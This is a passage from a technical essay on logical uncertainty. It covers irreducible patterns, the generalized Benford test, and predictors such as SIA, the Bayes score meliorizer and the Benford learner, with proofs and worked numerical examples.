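A program in group ℓ breaks the inequality only if Φ(W) reaches at least 2^ℓ · c, which has probability at most ε^(2^ℓ). The group contains at most 2^(2^(ℓ+1)) programs, and this number equals 4^(2^ℓ). So the probability that any program in the group breaks the inequality is at most (4ε)^(2^ℓ). Over all groups, the total is at most

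4ε + (4ε)² + (4ε)⁴ + (4ε)⁸ + ...

With ε = 1/400, this is 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.00000001 + ..., or about 1%. For example, there may be more than four billion programs of 16 to 31 bits, but each fails with probability at most 400^(−16), so together they contribute about 10^(−32).

Choosing ε small enough makes the total arbitrarily small, though a smaller ε requires a larger c. The probability that no c works is therefore zero, which completes the proof.

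The sum is also the reason the allowance contains k(W). Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so the probability of failure has to fall exponentially with length to keep the total finite. Allowing longer programs a larger deviation makes the probability fall this fast.

The proposition shows that the definition is not too strict for a random process. It gives no information about any actual set of mathematical sentences, since whether ZFC proves a sentence is not a matter of chance.

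### Older definitions of randomness

Richard von Mises proposed in 1919 to define randomness by selecting subsequences, and Wang (1996) recounts what became of the proposal in *Randomness and Complexity*. Von Mises wanted to base probability theory on infinite sequences he called Kollektivs, or collectives. In a collective, the share of each outcome has a limit, and the limit is the same in every subsequence chosen by an "admissible" rule. An admissible rule can't use a term's value to determine whether to select that term. For a gambler, this means no system for choosing when to bet changes the odds.

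Von Mises did not say precisely which rules he meant. Abraham Wald showed that the idea is consistent if there are only countably many rules, because almost every sequence of coin flips is then a collective. Alonzo Church suggested allowing rules that a computer program can carry out.

The coin-flip proposition resembles Wald's theorem, since there are only countably many programs. But Wald needed only that each rule fails with probability zero, because countably many zeros add up to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues want a definite rate of convergence with the same c for every program, so they must estimate how likely each program is to fail and show that the estimates have a finite sum.

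In 1939 Jean Ville found a flaw in von Mises's plan to build probability theory on collectives. For any countable set of rules, he constructed a collective that violates the law of the iterated logarithm. Its running share of one outcome approaches 1/2 but never falls below it, whereas the share in real coin flips keeps crossing 1/2. This ended von Mises's plan, and later definitions of randomness required more than stable frequencies.

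Irreducible patterns fix half of this flaw. The inequality limits how far a share may deviate from p, as the law of the iterated logarithm does, but the definition does not require the share to deviate at all or to cross p.

Later researchers also limited the time a test for randomness may take. Wang names Claus Schnorr and Ker-I Ko among those who introduced such limits. Ko's *On the notion of infinite pseudorandom sequences* (1986), which Garrabrant and colleagues cite, gives three definitions of a sequence that looks random to every polynomial-time program. One follows von Mises, and Ko proves it weaker than the other two.

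Wang describes a weakness in Ko's version of von Mises's idea, in which a program guesses each term of a sequence from the terms before it, and the share of correct guesses must approach 1/2. If a sequence meets this condition, it still does after the terms at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are replaced with 0, because these positions are too rare to affect the average over all guesses. Yet anyone can predict the terms at those positions perfectly.

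The definition of an irreducible pattern does not have this defect. A rule that selects only positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives a share of 0, and the inequality counts only the m terms that the rule selects, however far apart they are. Wang and others corrected Ko's definition in a similar way, by letting the program abstain and judging it only on the guesses it makes.

The rules of von Mises, Church and Ko can use all the earlier terms of the sequence, whereas a selection rule for an irreducible pattern receives only N and must compute any earlier truth values it uses within T(N) steps. Neighbouring sentences may therefore depend on each other. For instance, one coin flip could decide the truth values of two sentences in a row, and the set would still almost surely be an irreducible pattern. This is reasonable, because the fact that both sentences have the same truth value doesn't help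 a predictor that cannot compute the first.

In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues say they tailored the definition to their needs, since the theory of algorithmic randomness generally covers all computable tests, with no time limit, and focuses on p = 1/2. They believe that any reasonable definition inspired by that theory would imply theirs.

Wang's results give this belief some support. He proves that the law of the iterated logarithm holds for sequences against which no polynomial-time betting strategy can win an unlimited amount. He also shows that a subsequence picked out by a quick rule keeps this kind of randomness. The definition of an irreducible pattern requires a single constant c for all rules, which these results do not directly provide.

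If the belief is right, using the weaker definition is a strength, because more sets qualify as irreducible patterns, so a predictor has to get more patterns right.

### The generalized Benford test

A predictor M that answers within O(R(N)) steps passes the generalized Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern S, the probabilities M(N) for N in S converge to the pattern's probability p.

The generalized test fixes the predictor before choosing the patterns. The predictor receives only a sentence's position N, and must work out from it both which pattern the sentence belongs to and the value of p. A hand-picked constant can be right for at most one value of p.

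Two patterns cannot require different probabilities for infinitely many of the same sentences, which would make the test impossible to pass. Suppose two patterns, with probabilities p and q, have infinitely many sentences in common. The program that recognises the second pattern is a quick selection rule on the first, so the fraction of these common sentences that are true must approach p. By the same argument with the roles reversed, it must also approach q, so p = q. Patterns with different probabilities can therefore have only finitely many sentences in common, and these do not affect the limits.

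If the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2), then every predictor that passes the generalized test also passes the original one. If they don't, a predictor can pass the generalized test and fail the original one, but it would be right to fail because log10(2) would be the wrong target. The generalized test doesn't depend on the unproved conjecture about 3↑ⁿ3, which only determines whether the test covers this example.

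The generalized test also handles cases that previously needed separate treatment. In the original Ackermann sequence, the exceptions at powers of 10 form a pattern with p = 1, and the rest presumably form another with p = 0.301. If the sentences "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 2" are an irreducible pattern with probability 0.176, a predictor that converges to 0.9 on them now fails.

### No constant passes

Repeatedly putting "it is not the case that it is not the case that" in front of a theorem ψ, such as "1 + 1 = 2", gives an infinite series of theorems. A program can recognise them quickly by removing the negations in pairs and checking whether ψ is left. Every sentence that a selection rule picks from the series is provable, so the deviation from 1 is always zero and the series is an irreducible pattern with p = 1. Starting instead from a refutable sentence, such as "1 + 1 = 3", gives a pattern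 with p = 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues use these double negations to show that their own algorithm, the Benford learner, converges to 1 on every theorem and to 0 on every refutable sentence. The argument relies only on the algorithm passing the generalized test, so it holds for any predictor that passes. The constant predictor is off by 0.699 on theorems and by 0.301 on refutable sentences, and no other constant can converge to both 1 and 0.

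This rules out constants, but not slightly cleverer cheats. A program could remove double negations and then spend its time searching for a proof or disproof of the remaining sentence. It would answer 1 if it found a proof, 0 if it found a disproof, and log10(2) otherwise. Adding double negations increases N and gives the search more time, so the program eventually gives the right value for every provable or refutable sentence. It also passes the original Benford test, even though log10(2) is still hard-coded.

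To catch this program, we need patterns that a search for proofs cannot settle. One candidate uses the Goldbach conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let the n-th sentence be "every even number from 4 to 3↑ⁿ3 is the sum of two primes". Each sentence can be proved or disproved by checking the numbers one at a time, but the check soon becomes too long to carry out.

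If the conjecture is true, all the sentences are true, and they form an irreducible pattern with p = 1. If it is false, all but finitely many of them are false, and a large enough c allows for the exceptions, so the pattern has p = 0. Either way, a predictor that passes the generalized test must converge to the right answer. If the conjecture is true but ZFC can't prove it, the proof-searching program may find no proofs of the later sentences and keep answering 0.301. A predictor that passes the test would instead have to generalise from the cases it could check, as mathematicians do when they come to believe a conjecture.

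### The missing examples

In the patterns so far, p is 1 or 0. The generalized test was supposed to reward answers like 0.301, which requires patterns where p is strictly between 0 and 1.

Nobody has proved that any natural sequence of sentences is such a pattern. For 3↑ⁿ3, both the frequency assumption and the no-shortcut assumption are unproved, and proving that a specific problem has no fast method is notoriously hard. The same is true of the other plausible examples, such as extremely remote digits of π.

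Artificial examples are easier to find. Ko shows that a computer with double-exponential time can produce a sequence that looks random to every polynomial-time program, and Wang reports similar results for exponential time. The terms are chosen so that each fast program in turn fails to predict them. The same method should produce irreducible patterns with p = 1/2, in which the n-th sentence gives the n-th term of the constructed sequence. The proof-searching program would fail on such a pattern because it has time to compute only the early terms and would answer 0.301 for the rest.

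So the generalized test is probably not empty, and it answers the charge of hand-picking about as well as a definition can. A programmer could still write a special case for any one pattern, but not for all of them. What the definition can't do is show that the sentences mathematicians care about fall into patterns of this kind. (Average-case complexity, the study of how hard a problem is on typical inputs, suggests another version of the definition, but it too needs unproved assumptions to cover examples like 3↑ⁿ3.)

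### Sentences outside the patterns

Many families of sentences do not form an irreducible pattern. One example is the family of claims, one for each n, that the fractional part of log10(3↑ⁿ3) is smaller than the fractional part of n√2. If the first fractional part is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is too hard to compute, then the reasonable probability for the n-th sentence is the fractional part of n√2. This number is quick to compute but differs for every n, so no single p fits the whole family. The test applies only to quickly recognizable parts of the family where the probability approaches one value.

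The test also cannot assess answers to single questions, so a predictor could give the Riemann hypothesis any probability without affecting its result. The definition excludes undecidable sentences, even as occasional members of a pattern. *Benford Test with Gaps* tries to lift this restriction.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider the main drawback of their approach to be that it isn't designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit of more computing power, as earlier proposals were. They call combining the two approaches an important next step. They still regard passing the generalized test as "a fairly powerful property" because it implies an ability to notice many kinds of patterns in mathematics.

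The objection about limits still applies in full, and the constant c strengthens it. Suppose the first million sentences of a pattern are all true, and the later truth values behave like flips of a coin with p = 0.301. At m = 1,000,000, the share of true sentences differs from p by 0.699, which the bound for a one-bit rule allows only if c is above 430. But c can be as large as needed, so this set is still an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301. The generalized test does not distinguish between a predictor that answers 0.301 to each of the first million sentences and one that answers 1, although the first is badly wrong every time and the second is always right.

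## Predictors that sample programs by past success

A predictor could pass the test without a hard-coded probability if it learned from examples. It would work out the truth of some early sentences in the list, look for programs that reproduce those answers, and apply those programs to new sentences. Garrabrant described an algorithm of this kind in June 2015 and called it SIA, for "Solomonoff induction inspired approach". He presented the failed attempt because he found the reason for its failure surprising.

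### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, predicts the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. It weights each program by the probability of producing it with fair coin flips, one per bit, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. It then discards the programs whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. After a long run of 010101, most of the remaining weight belongs to short programs that alternate forever, so the method predicts a 0.

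*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the guarantee that made the method famous. If a computable process produces the sequence, even a random one such as a weighted coin, the predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities. A small starting weight does only limited harm. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, a mixture's total score is at most log(1/w) worse than that of any member with starting weight w. For w = 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Since any positive weights give a guarantee of this kind, Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the method's success.

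No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and no computable method can match its guarantee. Sterkenburg gives a simple form of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of 50% or less.

The method also ignores running time, which is a problem for mathematical sentences. A slow program that searches for proofs fits all the known answers, so the method would select it, but it wouldn't help a predictor with limited time. Wei Dai described an even less useful program in the comments on *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018). It searches all proofs up to length 10^100, reports what it finds, and flips a coin for every other sentence. This program is short and agrees with everything anyone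 is likely to prove, but it would answer 50% for 3↑³3.

### How SIA works

SIA limits the running time of the programs it samples. As before, T(N) is the basic time allowance for a sampled program on sentence N, and R(N) is the larger allowance for the whole predictor. (The pseudocode in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* swaps the two letters.) SIA also needs a slow program E that prints the true answers in order. For mathematics, E prints 1 if the sentence has a proof below a certain length and 0 otherwise.

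To answer sentence N, SIA does the following:

1. It runs E for as long as the allowance permits, which gives the first n answers, where n is far smaller than N.
2. It draws a random program, which may itself flip coins. Each extra bit of length makes a program eight times less likely to come up.
3. It runs this program and compares the first n outputs with E's answers. After a single mismatch it goes back to step 2.
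4. Once a program has matched all n answers, SIA outputs that program's answer to sentence N.

SIA therefore outputs a 0 or a 1, and its probability for a sentence is the chance that it outputs a 1. It also draws a random multiplier for the time allowance, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. This allows slightly slower programs to be considered, but at a disadvantage.

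The search in steps 2 and 3 ends because fair coin flips replace any answers missing when a program runs out of time, so even a program that prints nothing matches n answers with probability 2^(−n). SIA needs at most a constant multiple of 2^n draws on average, and the pseudocode allows time for 4^n, which keeps n very small. With N² steps for each sampled program and N⁴ overall, SIA can check at most eight early answers by the time it reaches sentence 1,000,000.

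Garrabrant had a plausible reason to expect SIA to succeed. Suppose a program M does well in general but gives poor probabilities to the sentences about first digits. Someone could modify it to answer "true" to those sentences 30.1% of the time and to copy M on all others. SIA draws the modified program less often because it is longer, but that penalty is fixed, while the program's advantage in matching the answers about first digits keeps growing.

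For example, 100 extra bits make the modified program about 10^90 times rarer. If M flips a fair coin on these sentences, the modified program gains about 8.5% on M with each one and makes up the difference after about 2,550.

### The weak Benford test

The argument works best when only the sentences about first digits matter. In the weak Benford test, E prints the true answers to those sentences and 0 for every other sentence in the list. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* calls the distinction between the weak and full tests informal, because only the predictor's target string of bits changes.

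Garrabrant claimed that SIA passes the weak test and probably fails the full one. A commenter doubted that he could prove even the first part. Any particular program with the wrong probabilities eventually loses to the modified one, but there are infinitely many such programs, and a different one might be in the lead at every stage.

Garrabrant replied that a single program could then exploit all of them. Let A be a program that picks another program at random, favouring short ones, and runs it. Each extra bit of length makes A half as likely to pick a program, but makes SIA one-eighth as likely. If a program of ℓ bits leads in SIA, it has overcome a penalty of about 8^ℓ. The penalty for the same program in A is only about 2^ℓ, so A beats the 30.1% coin by a factor of about 4^ℓ. If new programs kept taking the lead, ℓ would grow without limit, and so would A's advantage. This contradicts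 the no-shortcut assumption, which allows at most a constant-factor advantage.

This is only a proof sketch. Garrabrant said he had not written up the complete proof neatly because he was working on a better algorithm. He also thought that passing the weak test was "not that impressive".

### A sequence on which SIA fails

The clearest case against SIA is a made-up sequence in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, from a post dated 22 July 2015. It uses a function f whose values are 0 or 1. For large n, a program can compute f(n) in 2ⁿ steps, but with less time no program can consistently predict it better than a coin that comes up 1 a third of the time. The program E prints:

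- f(N) at every even position N
- f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k) at every odd position 2k+1

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

A sampled program may run for at most N² steps at position N, which is far too few to compute f(N) when N is large. The right probability of a 1 at even positions is therefore 1/3. At odd positions, the output is 1 when exactly one of two independent bits is 1. Each bit is 1 with probability 1/3, so the right probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

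The case k = 3 shows how the two kinds of position interact.

| Position | E prints | Steps allowed | f(7), which takes 128 steps | f(1000), which takes 2^1000 steps | Right probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | f(7) XOR f(1000) | 49 | out of reach | out of reach | 4/9 |
| 1000 | f(1000) | 1,000,000 | easy | out of reach | 1/3 |

By position 1000, a program has already given an answer for position 7, and it now has time to compute f(7). E prints the same bit at both positions if f(7) = 0 and opposite bits if f(7) = 1. A program whose answers break this rule is wrong at one of the two positions, and SIA will discard it once E has printed both bits. A program that copies its earlier answer when f(7) = 0 and reverses it when f(7) = 1 will be right at position 1000 if it was right at position 7.

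A program that answers 4/9 at the odd position and then, independently, 1/3 at position 10^k must guess correctly twice for every k, while the copying program needs only one correct guess. The second guess is right with probability 2/3 when the true bit is 0 and 1/3 when it is 1, so the program's chance of survival relative to the copying program's falls by a factor of 1.5 or 3 each time. After ten values of k, the copying program is typically about 580 times as likely to have survived, and this ratio keeps growing without limit.

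So SIA ends up drawing copying programs. Their earlier answer was 1 with probability 4/9, so at position 10^k they output 1 with probability 4/9 if they copy it and 5/9 if they reverse it. SIA's probability switches between these two values and never settles at 1/3. Copying happens two thirds of the time, so its average is 13/27, or about 0.48, which is also wrong.

(Garrabrant's example gives the whole of SIA N³ steps. Taken literally, the pseudocode then never runs E beyond its first step, so SIA learns almost nothing. Allowing N⁴ steps fixes this and leaves the argument unchanged.)

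### One score for all the answers

SIA selects programs by their chance of getting all the checked answers right. A program can raise this chance by making a new answer agree with an old guess, even one made with much less time. In the example, the program guessed at position 7 without knowledge of f(7), so that guess carries no information about f(1000) and should not affect the answer at position 1000.

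A better response to learning f(7) would be to revise the probability for position 7 to 1/3 if f(7) = 0 and to 2/3 if f(7) = 1. But the program has already output that probability and cannot change it, so it can make its old and new probabilities agree only by changing the new one.

Garrabrant gave a related example in the 2018 discussion of cousin_it's post. Every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, and the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable. He then adds to Solomonoff's mixture a hypothesis that gets every odd bit right but occasionally gives a 90% probability that an even bit is 0. Each odd bit doubles its weight relative to hypotheses that give either value a 50% probability, while each bad prediction about an even bit divides its weight by ten. Four odd bits are enough to make up for one such mistake. The hypothesis can therefore keep its influence forever and repeatedly spoil the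 predictions for the even bits, even though "every even bit is 1" is a very simple pattern.

cousin_it objected that this is a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases in which the prior gives the true sequence probability 0. A predictor for mathematics is in a similar position, since no program quick enough to be useful gets all of mathematics right.

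In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy cited a 2011 paper in which Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that one version of Solomonoff induction learns regular bits scattered among irregular ones. The result covers bits that follow a definite rule, such as "always 1". The Benford test requires a version for bits that behave like flips of a weighted coin, and Kosoy knew of none.

### Demski's objection

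Garrabrant's first argument against SIA, in June, used the first digits of the Ackermann numbers A(n) = n↑ⁿn instead of the function f. Let tₙ be the sentence "A(n) begins with a 1 if and only if A(A(n)) begins with a 1". If neither digit can be computed in time, tₙ should get probability 0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.579. By the time SIA reaches the test's sentence "A(A(n)) begins with a 1", it may have computed the first digit of A(n). The successful programs would then output a probability consistent with the one they gave tₙ, which is 0.579 if A(n) begins with a 1 and 0.421 if it doesn't, instead of 0.301.

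Abram Demski, who had worked on logical uncertainty with Garrabrant since 2014, replied that the argument did not work as stated. The list also contains the sentence "A(n) begins with a 1", and a program can store its guess about that sentence and use it when evaluating tₙ. The program can accept tₙ with probability 0.301 if it guessed "true" and 0.699 if it guessed "false". SIA later discards the programs that guessed wrongly about A(n). The remaining programs can copy their answer to tₙ if they guessed "true" and reverse it if they guessed "false". In both cases they accept "A(A(n)) begins with a 1" with probability 0.301, which is correct.

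Garrabrant answered that SIA would then be wrong about the sentences tₙ, which also look like flips of a weighted coin. This does not seem to follow, because before E reveals the first digit of A(n), a program that follows Demski's recipe accepts tₙ with probability 0.301 × 0.301 + 0.699 × 0.699, which is the required 0.579.

Garrabrant's other reply meets the objection. He removed every sentence from the list except the tₙ and the sentences about A(A(n)). Because A(n) no longer appears by itself, SIA cannot discard programs for guessing wrongly about it, and the answers 0.579 and 0.421 return. Demski agreed that this version works and went through it step by step, though he said it was still not a proof. (He added that the wrong answers would average out to 0.301, but his own figures give about 0.468.) Similarly, f(2k+1) appears in the July sequence only in combination with f(10^k).

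SIA's code works the same way whatever E prints, and Garrabrant saw no reason to expect better results on the full list of sentences than on the shortened one. He admitted that he had no proof that SIA fails the original Benford test. He also believed, much more broadly, that any program will inevitably fail if it goes through other programs, scores them by how many answers they get right, and samples them by score and complexity, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* leaves as a conjecture.

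### Letting programs skip questions

A group called MIRIxLA later devised the Bayes score meliorizer ("meliorize" means improve), an algorithm that samples programs but does not require them to answer everything. Its programs print probabilities instead of guesses, and they can skip a sentence by printing a number that is not between 0 and 1.

To assign a probability to sentence N, the meliorizer samples N programs and keeps those that answer sentence N and print their first n numbers within 2ⁿ steps. It starts with the first program as its current choice and compares each later program with the current choice in turn. In each comparison, it goes in order through the sentences that both programs answer, spending up to N steps on each and stopping at the first one it can neither prove nor disprove. For each program, it multiplies together the probabilities given to the correct answers before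 that point. The n-th program replaces the current choice if its product is at least n times as large. After the last comparison, the meliorizer outputs the current choice's probability for sentence N.

The rising threshold protects against programs that have merely stored some answers. A program that has stored 20 answers gains a factor of 2^20, or about a million, over a program that always answers 1/2. But a particular string of 20 bits turns up in about one random program in a million, so by the time such a program is sampled, the threshold is typically about a million as well.

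On the July sequence, a challenger can answer 1/3 at the positions 10^k and skip everything else. Suppose the currently favored program answers 4/9 or 5/9 there, as SIA does. Agreement with the favored program's earlier answers no longer helps that program, because the challenger skipped those questions. At each position both programs answer, the challenger gains about 5%, which compounds to a factor of about 155 after a hundred positions.

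The proposal includes a sketch of a proof that the meliorizer passes the generalized Benford test for every irreducible pattern whose probability p is rational. Let C be the program that answers p on the pattern and skips all other sentences.

- For large N, the sample almost certainly contains C. With probability as close to 1 as we like, the programs sampled before C are all shorter than some fixed length, so there are only finitely many to consider.
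- Given enough checked sentences, C defeats any of these programs that does much worse on the pattern. So either C takes over, or the reigning program is worse than C by at most a constant factor.
- A later challenger could defeat C only by doing much better than p on a quickly recognizable part of the pattern, which the definition of an irreducible pattern rules out.
- The final program is therefore at most a constant factor worse than C. If its answers kept straying from p, it would fall behind by more than any constant, so they must converge to p.

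Read literally, this excludes the Benford test's own target, because log10(2) is irrational and the sampled programs print rational numbers. This gap looks easy to close. A program could print log10(2) to more and more decimal places, and if the rounding errors shrank quickly enough, it would lose only a constant factor in total. The author suspected that a similar method could work for every p.

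If the sketch is right, Garrabrant's wider conjecture has to be narrowed from all methods that sample and score programs to those that score programs on all the questions together.

The group was excited about the meliorizer for a while, but its author set it aside because it was not much better than Garrabrant and colleagues' Benford learner, which goes through programs in order instead of sampling them. The main disappointment was that the meliorizer did not seem to match or beat every program it samples when no single program describes the truth well. This may be partly because each challenge uses a different set of shared questions. If program B defeats program A and program C then defeats B, C may still do worse than A on the questions that A and C share.

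### Making the old guesses again

Another proposal, iterated resource-bounded Solomonoff induction (IRBSI), keeps SIA's general approach but gives all the guesses the same amount of time. Garrabrant developed it after conversations with Benja Fallenstein at MIRI.

To predict bit n, IRBSI discards all its earlier guesses and builds a new n-bit string, one bit at a time. For each bit, it samples programs until it finds one that correctly predicts every known bit of E from the bits before it. It then runs this program on the new string so far, for up to 2ⁿ steps, to get the next bit. The last bit of the string is its prediction for bit n.

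The time allowed for the known bits depends on which bit IRBSI is about to add. If n = 100 and it is adding bit 50, a program has 2^60 steps to predict bit 10 of E and 2^61 steps for bit 11. The allowance doubles with each bit, reaching 2^100 steps for the new bit. If E is slow enough, the whole procedure takes roughly n · 2^n steps.

Garrabrant reasoned that the Solomonoff approach gives good probabilities for a bit when the previous bits are known. It goes wrong when it applies those probabilities to previous bits that are only guesses made with less time. IRBSI combines only guesses made with the same 2ⁿ steps.

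The July sequence shows how this could help, although f would have to be harder to compute, because the original f(n) can be computed in 2ⁿ steps. At position 10^k, IRBSI would guess the bit at position 2k+1 again, this time with enough time to compute f(2k+1). The new guess would be 1 with probability 1/3 if f(2k+1) = 0 and 2/3 if f(2k+1) = 1. Copying the guess in the first case and reversing it in the second would give 1 with the correct probability, 1/3, in either case.

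Garrabrant claimed no positive results for IRBSI and said only that it had a "nontrivial chance" of having some good properties. He thought it might also need adjustments like those in SIA, such as a stronger preference for short programs or an option to give a program extra time in exchange for a lower chance of being drawn.

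## The algorithm proved to pass: searching for a reference class

The Benford learner, which Garrabrant and colleagues proved passes the generalized Benford test, uses programs only to sort sentences into classes, not to guess whether they are true. It gives a new sentence a probability based on the share of true sentences in a class that contains it.

Choosing a reference class is difficult because every sentence belongs to many classes, and the share of true sentences may differ between them. For example, "3↑⁴3 begins with a 1" is a sentence of set theory, but also a sentence about a first digit, a power of 3 and the sequence 3↑ⁿ3. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes the task as giving a claim the base rate of similar claims, "where part of the problem is figuring out what counts as a 'similar claim'".

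Statisticians call the set of similar cases a reference class. Garrabrant and colleagues look for a simple one that passes tests for pseudorandomness. If no quick program can find a part of the class where the share of true sentences differs from the share in the whole class, another class is unlikely to work better.

### What the learner counts

The learner receives a number N and has to give a probability for φ_N. It has a program L that searches for proofs. L accepts a number i if ZFC proves φ_i, rejects it if ZFC disproves φ_i, and otherwise runs forever.

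The learner considers every probability P = j/N with j = 0, 1, ..., N. For N = 1,000, these are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The grid gets finer as N grows, so it can approximate an irrational target such as log10(2) as closely as needed.

The algorithm also tries, in turn, every program of up to log N bits that accepts N within T(N) steps, whereas SIA drew programs at random. At N = 1,000,000 the limit is 19 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The limit rises with N, so every program eventually falls within it.

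Each of these programs appears in two roles:

- As X, it proposes a reference class, which consists of the sentences it accepts.
- As Y, it tests a proposed class by picking out part of it, namely the sentences that X and Y both accept.

For each pair X and Y, the learner counts how many sentences in the common part are true:

1. It goes through the numbers i = 1, 2, 3, ..., N and keeps those that X and Y both accept within T(i) steps.
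2. For each number it keeps, it runs L for up to T(N) steps to find out whether φ_i is true.
3. It stops counting at the first sentence that L has neither proved nor disproved by then.

Q_N(X,Y) is the number of sentences counted, and F_N(X,Y) is the share of them that L proved. I write Q and F when the pair is clear. If L settles 40 sentences before it fails to settle one, and it proves 12 of the 40, then Q = 40 and F = 0.3.

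L gets T(N) steps on every earlier sentence because the learner should use everything it can now compute about those sentences. X and Y get only T(i) steps on sentence i, which is what they would have had when that sentence was new. If Y had T(N) steps, it could compute which of the early sentences are true and accept only those, along with the new one. F would then be 1 for almost any class. Another Y could do the same with the false sentences, so no class would pass the tests.

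### Stopping at the first unsettled sentence

Step 3 looks wasteful because a single hard case makes the learner ignore all later sentences in the class, even though L may be able to settle thousands of them. Skipping the hard case and continuing would seem more natural.

Skipping causes trouble because true and false sentences can take different amounts of time to settle. For example, L can confirm that a block of a billion digits of π contains nine 7s in a row as soon as it finds them, but it has to check the whole block to refute the claim. So at any given moment, the sentences of this kind that L has settled are more likely to be true than the rest.

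In an extreme case, a class has 1,000 members, 300 of them true, and L has had time to settle all the true ones and none of the false ones. A count that skipped unsettled sentences would find 300 true out of 300. With the stopping rule, the count ends at the first false sentence. If the class begins with two true sentences and then a false one, the learner gets F = 1. This is just as wrong, but it is based on only two cases, and the score gives so small a sample almost no weight.

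The rule works because the counted sentences are always the first m members of the class for some m, and the inequality for irreducible patterns holds for every m at once. The inequality therefore applies even if the point where the count stops depends on which sentences are true.

Garrabrant writes in *Benford Test with Gaps* that every method he then knew for passing the test relied on this trick. One drawback is that a hard sentence near the start of a class blocks all the later ones, and an undecidable sentence blocks them forever.

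### The score

The learner combines the counts into a score for each X, Y and P:

B_N(X,Y,P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) )

K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the programs in bits, and a low score is good. (To avoid meaningless values for tiny Q, Garrabrant and colleagues set log q = 1 whenever q is below 2.)

The second quantity measures how badly P fits the part of the class that Y picks out. It grows with the gap between F and P, and for a fixed gap it grows almost as fast as √Q, since a gap of 0.2 is much stronger evidence of a bad fit in a million cases than in ten. The formula is a rearranged version of the inequality for irreducible patterns, so dividing by K(Y) again allows for stored answers. If P is the pattern's probability, the second quantity is the smallest c that satisfies the inequality for the selection rule Y.

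The first quantity, K(X), penalises complicated classes. Without this penalty, X could be a program that accepts only the new sentence. Such a class has no settled cases, so no evidence could count against any value of P.

The learner then outputs a P that achieves

min over P of max over Y of min over X of B_N(X,Y,P).

For each P and each test program Y, the learner finds the class X that gives P the lowest score. The final score of P is the highest of these scores over all Y, and the learner picks the P with the lowest final score.

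The informal description requires a single class to pass every test, but the formula lets P use a different X against each Y. This does not affect the theorem, because the same proof would work if the learner had to fix X before going through the tests. The example below would also still work.

The pseudocode in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* should skip any test program Y that does not accept the new sentence. Read literally, it instead gives the worst possible score, N, for such a Y. Every P then gets that score, and the algorithm always answers 0. The formula above avoids this because it only allows programs that accept N.

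### A worked example

Suppose that only three programs accept the new sentence:

- A 5-bit program accepts a broad class of sentences, half of which are true.
- A 10-bit program Z accepts a subclass of the broad class, in which 30% of the sentences are true.
- A 4-bit program accepts every sentence.

These lengths are unrealistically short, but they keep the numbers small. I will use the 4-bit program only as a test Y. (If it could also serve as X, the stopping rule would leave it with few cases of its own. Some of the scores would change, but not the winners.)

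The new sentence belongs to both classes, so 0.5 and 0.3 are both candidate answers. The table compares these two values at two stages. At the first, L has settled 10,000 sentences in Z and 100,000 in the broad class. At the second, it has settled a hundred times as many of each. Each entry is the lower of the two classes' scores against the test program in that row.

| Test program Y | P = 0.5, 10,000 cases in Z | P = 0.3, 10,000 cases in Z | P = 0.5, 1,000,000 cases in Z | P = 0.3, 1,000,000 cases in Z |
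| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (4 bits) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Broad class (5 bits) | 5 | 8.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Z (10 bits) | 5 | 5 | 12.3 | 5 |
| Final score (highest) | 5 | 10 | 12.3 | 10 |

At the first stage, 0.5 fits the broad class perfectly, so it scores at most 5 on two of the tests, from the 5 bits of that class. The only evidence against it comes from Z, where the gap of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 100 / (10 × 1.49), or about 1.3, well below 5. With the broad class, 0.3 scores 10.1 on the 4-bit test, because 100,000 cases show that the true share is 0.5. With Z, it fits perfectly but scores 10 because Z takes 10 bits. So 0.5 has the better score, 5 against 10.

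With a million cases in Z, the same gap of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 1,000 / (10 × 1.62), or about 12.3. Neither class can lower this value for 0.5, because the test uses only sentences in Z, which belong to both classes. The score for 0.3 is still 10, so 0.3 now wins. It takes the lead at about 650,000 settled cases in Z.

This is extremely cautious. In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.005, so a share of 30% would be 40 standard deviations below 50%. A statistician would have rejected 0.5 after about a hundred cases. The learner takes much longer because it divides the evidence by the length of the test program and then weighs the result against the length of the class program.

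Values of P close enough to 0.3 also tie with it, because their score is just the 10 bits of Z. With a million cases in Z, this includes every P from about 0.235 to 0.365. The pseudocode keeps the lowest of the tied values, so its answer would be about 0.235. With 100 million cases, the range is about 0.293 to 0.307, and it keeps narrowing as the data grow.

### Why it passes

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z now be a program that recognises S quickly. The theorem is that the learner's answers for sentences in S converge to p. The proof first establishes a fixed upper bound on the score of a value close to p, then shows that the scores of values far from p eventually exceed that bound.

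**The right value has a bounded score.** Set X = Z, and let P be p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N. For any test program Y, the definition of an irreducible pattern gives a constant c such that

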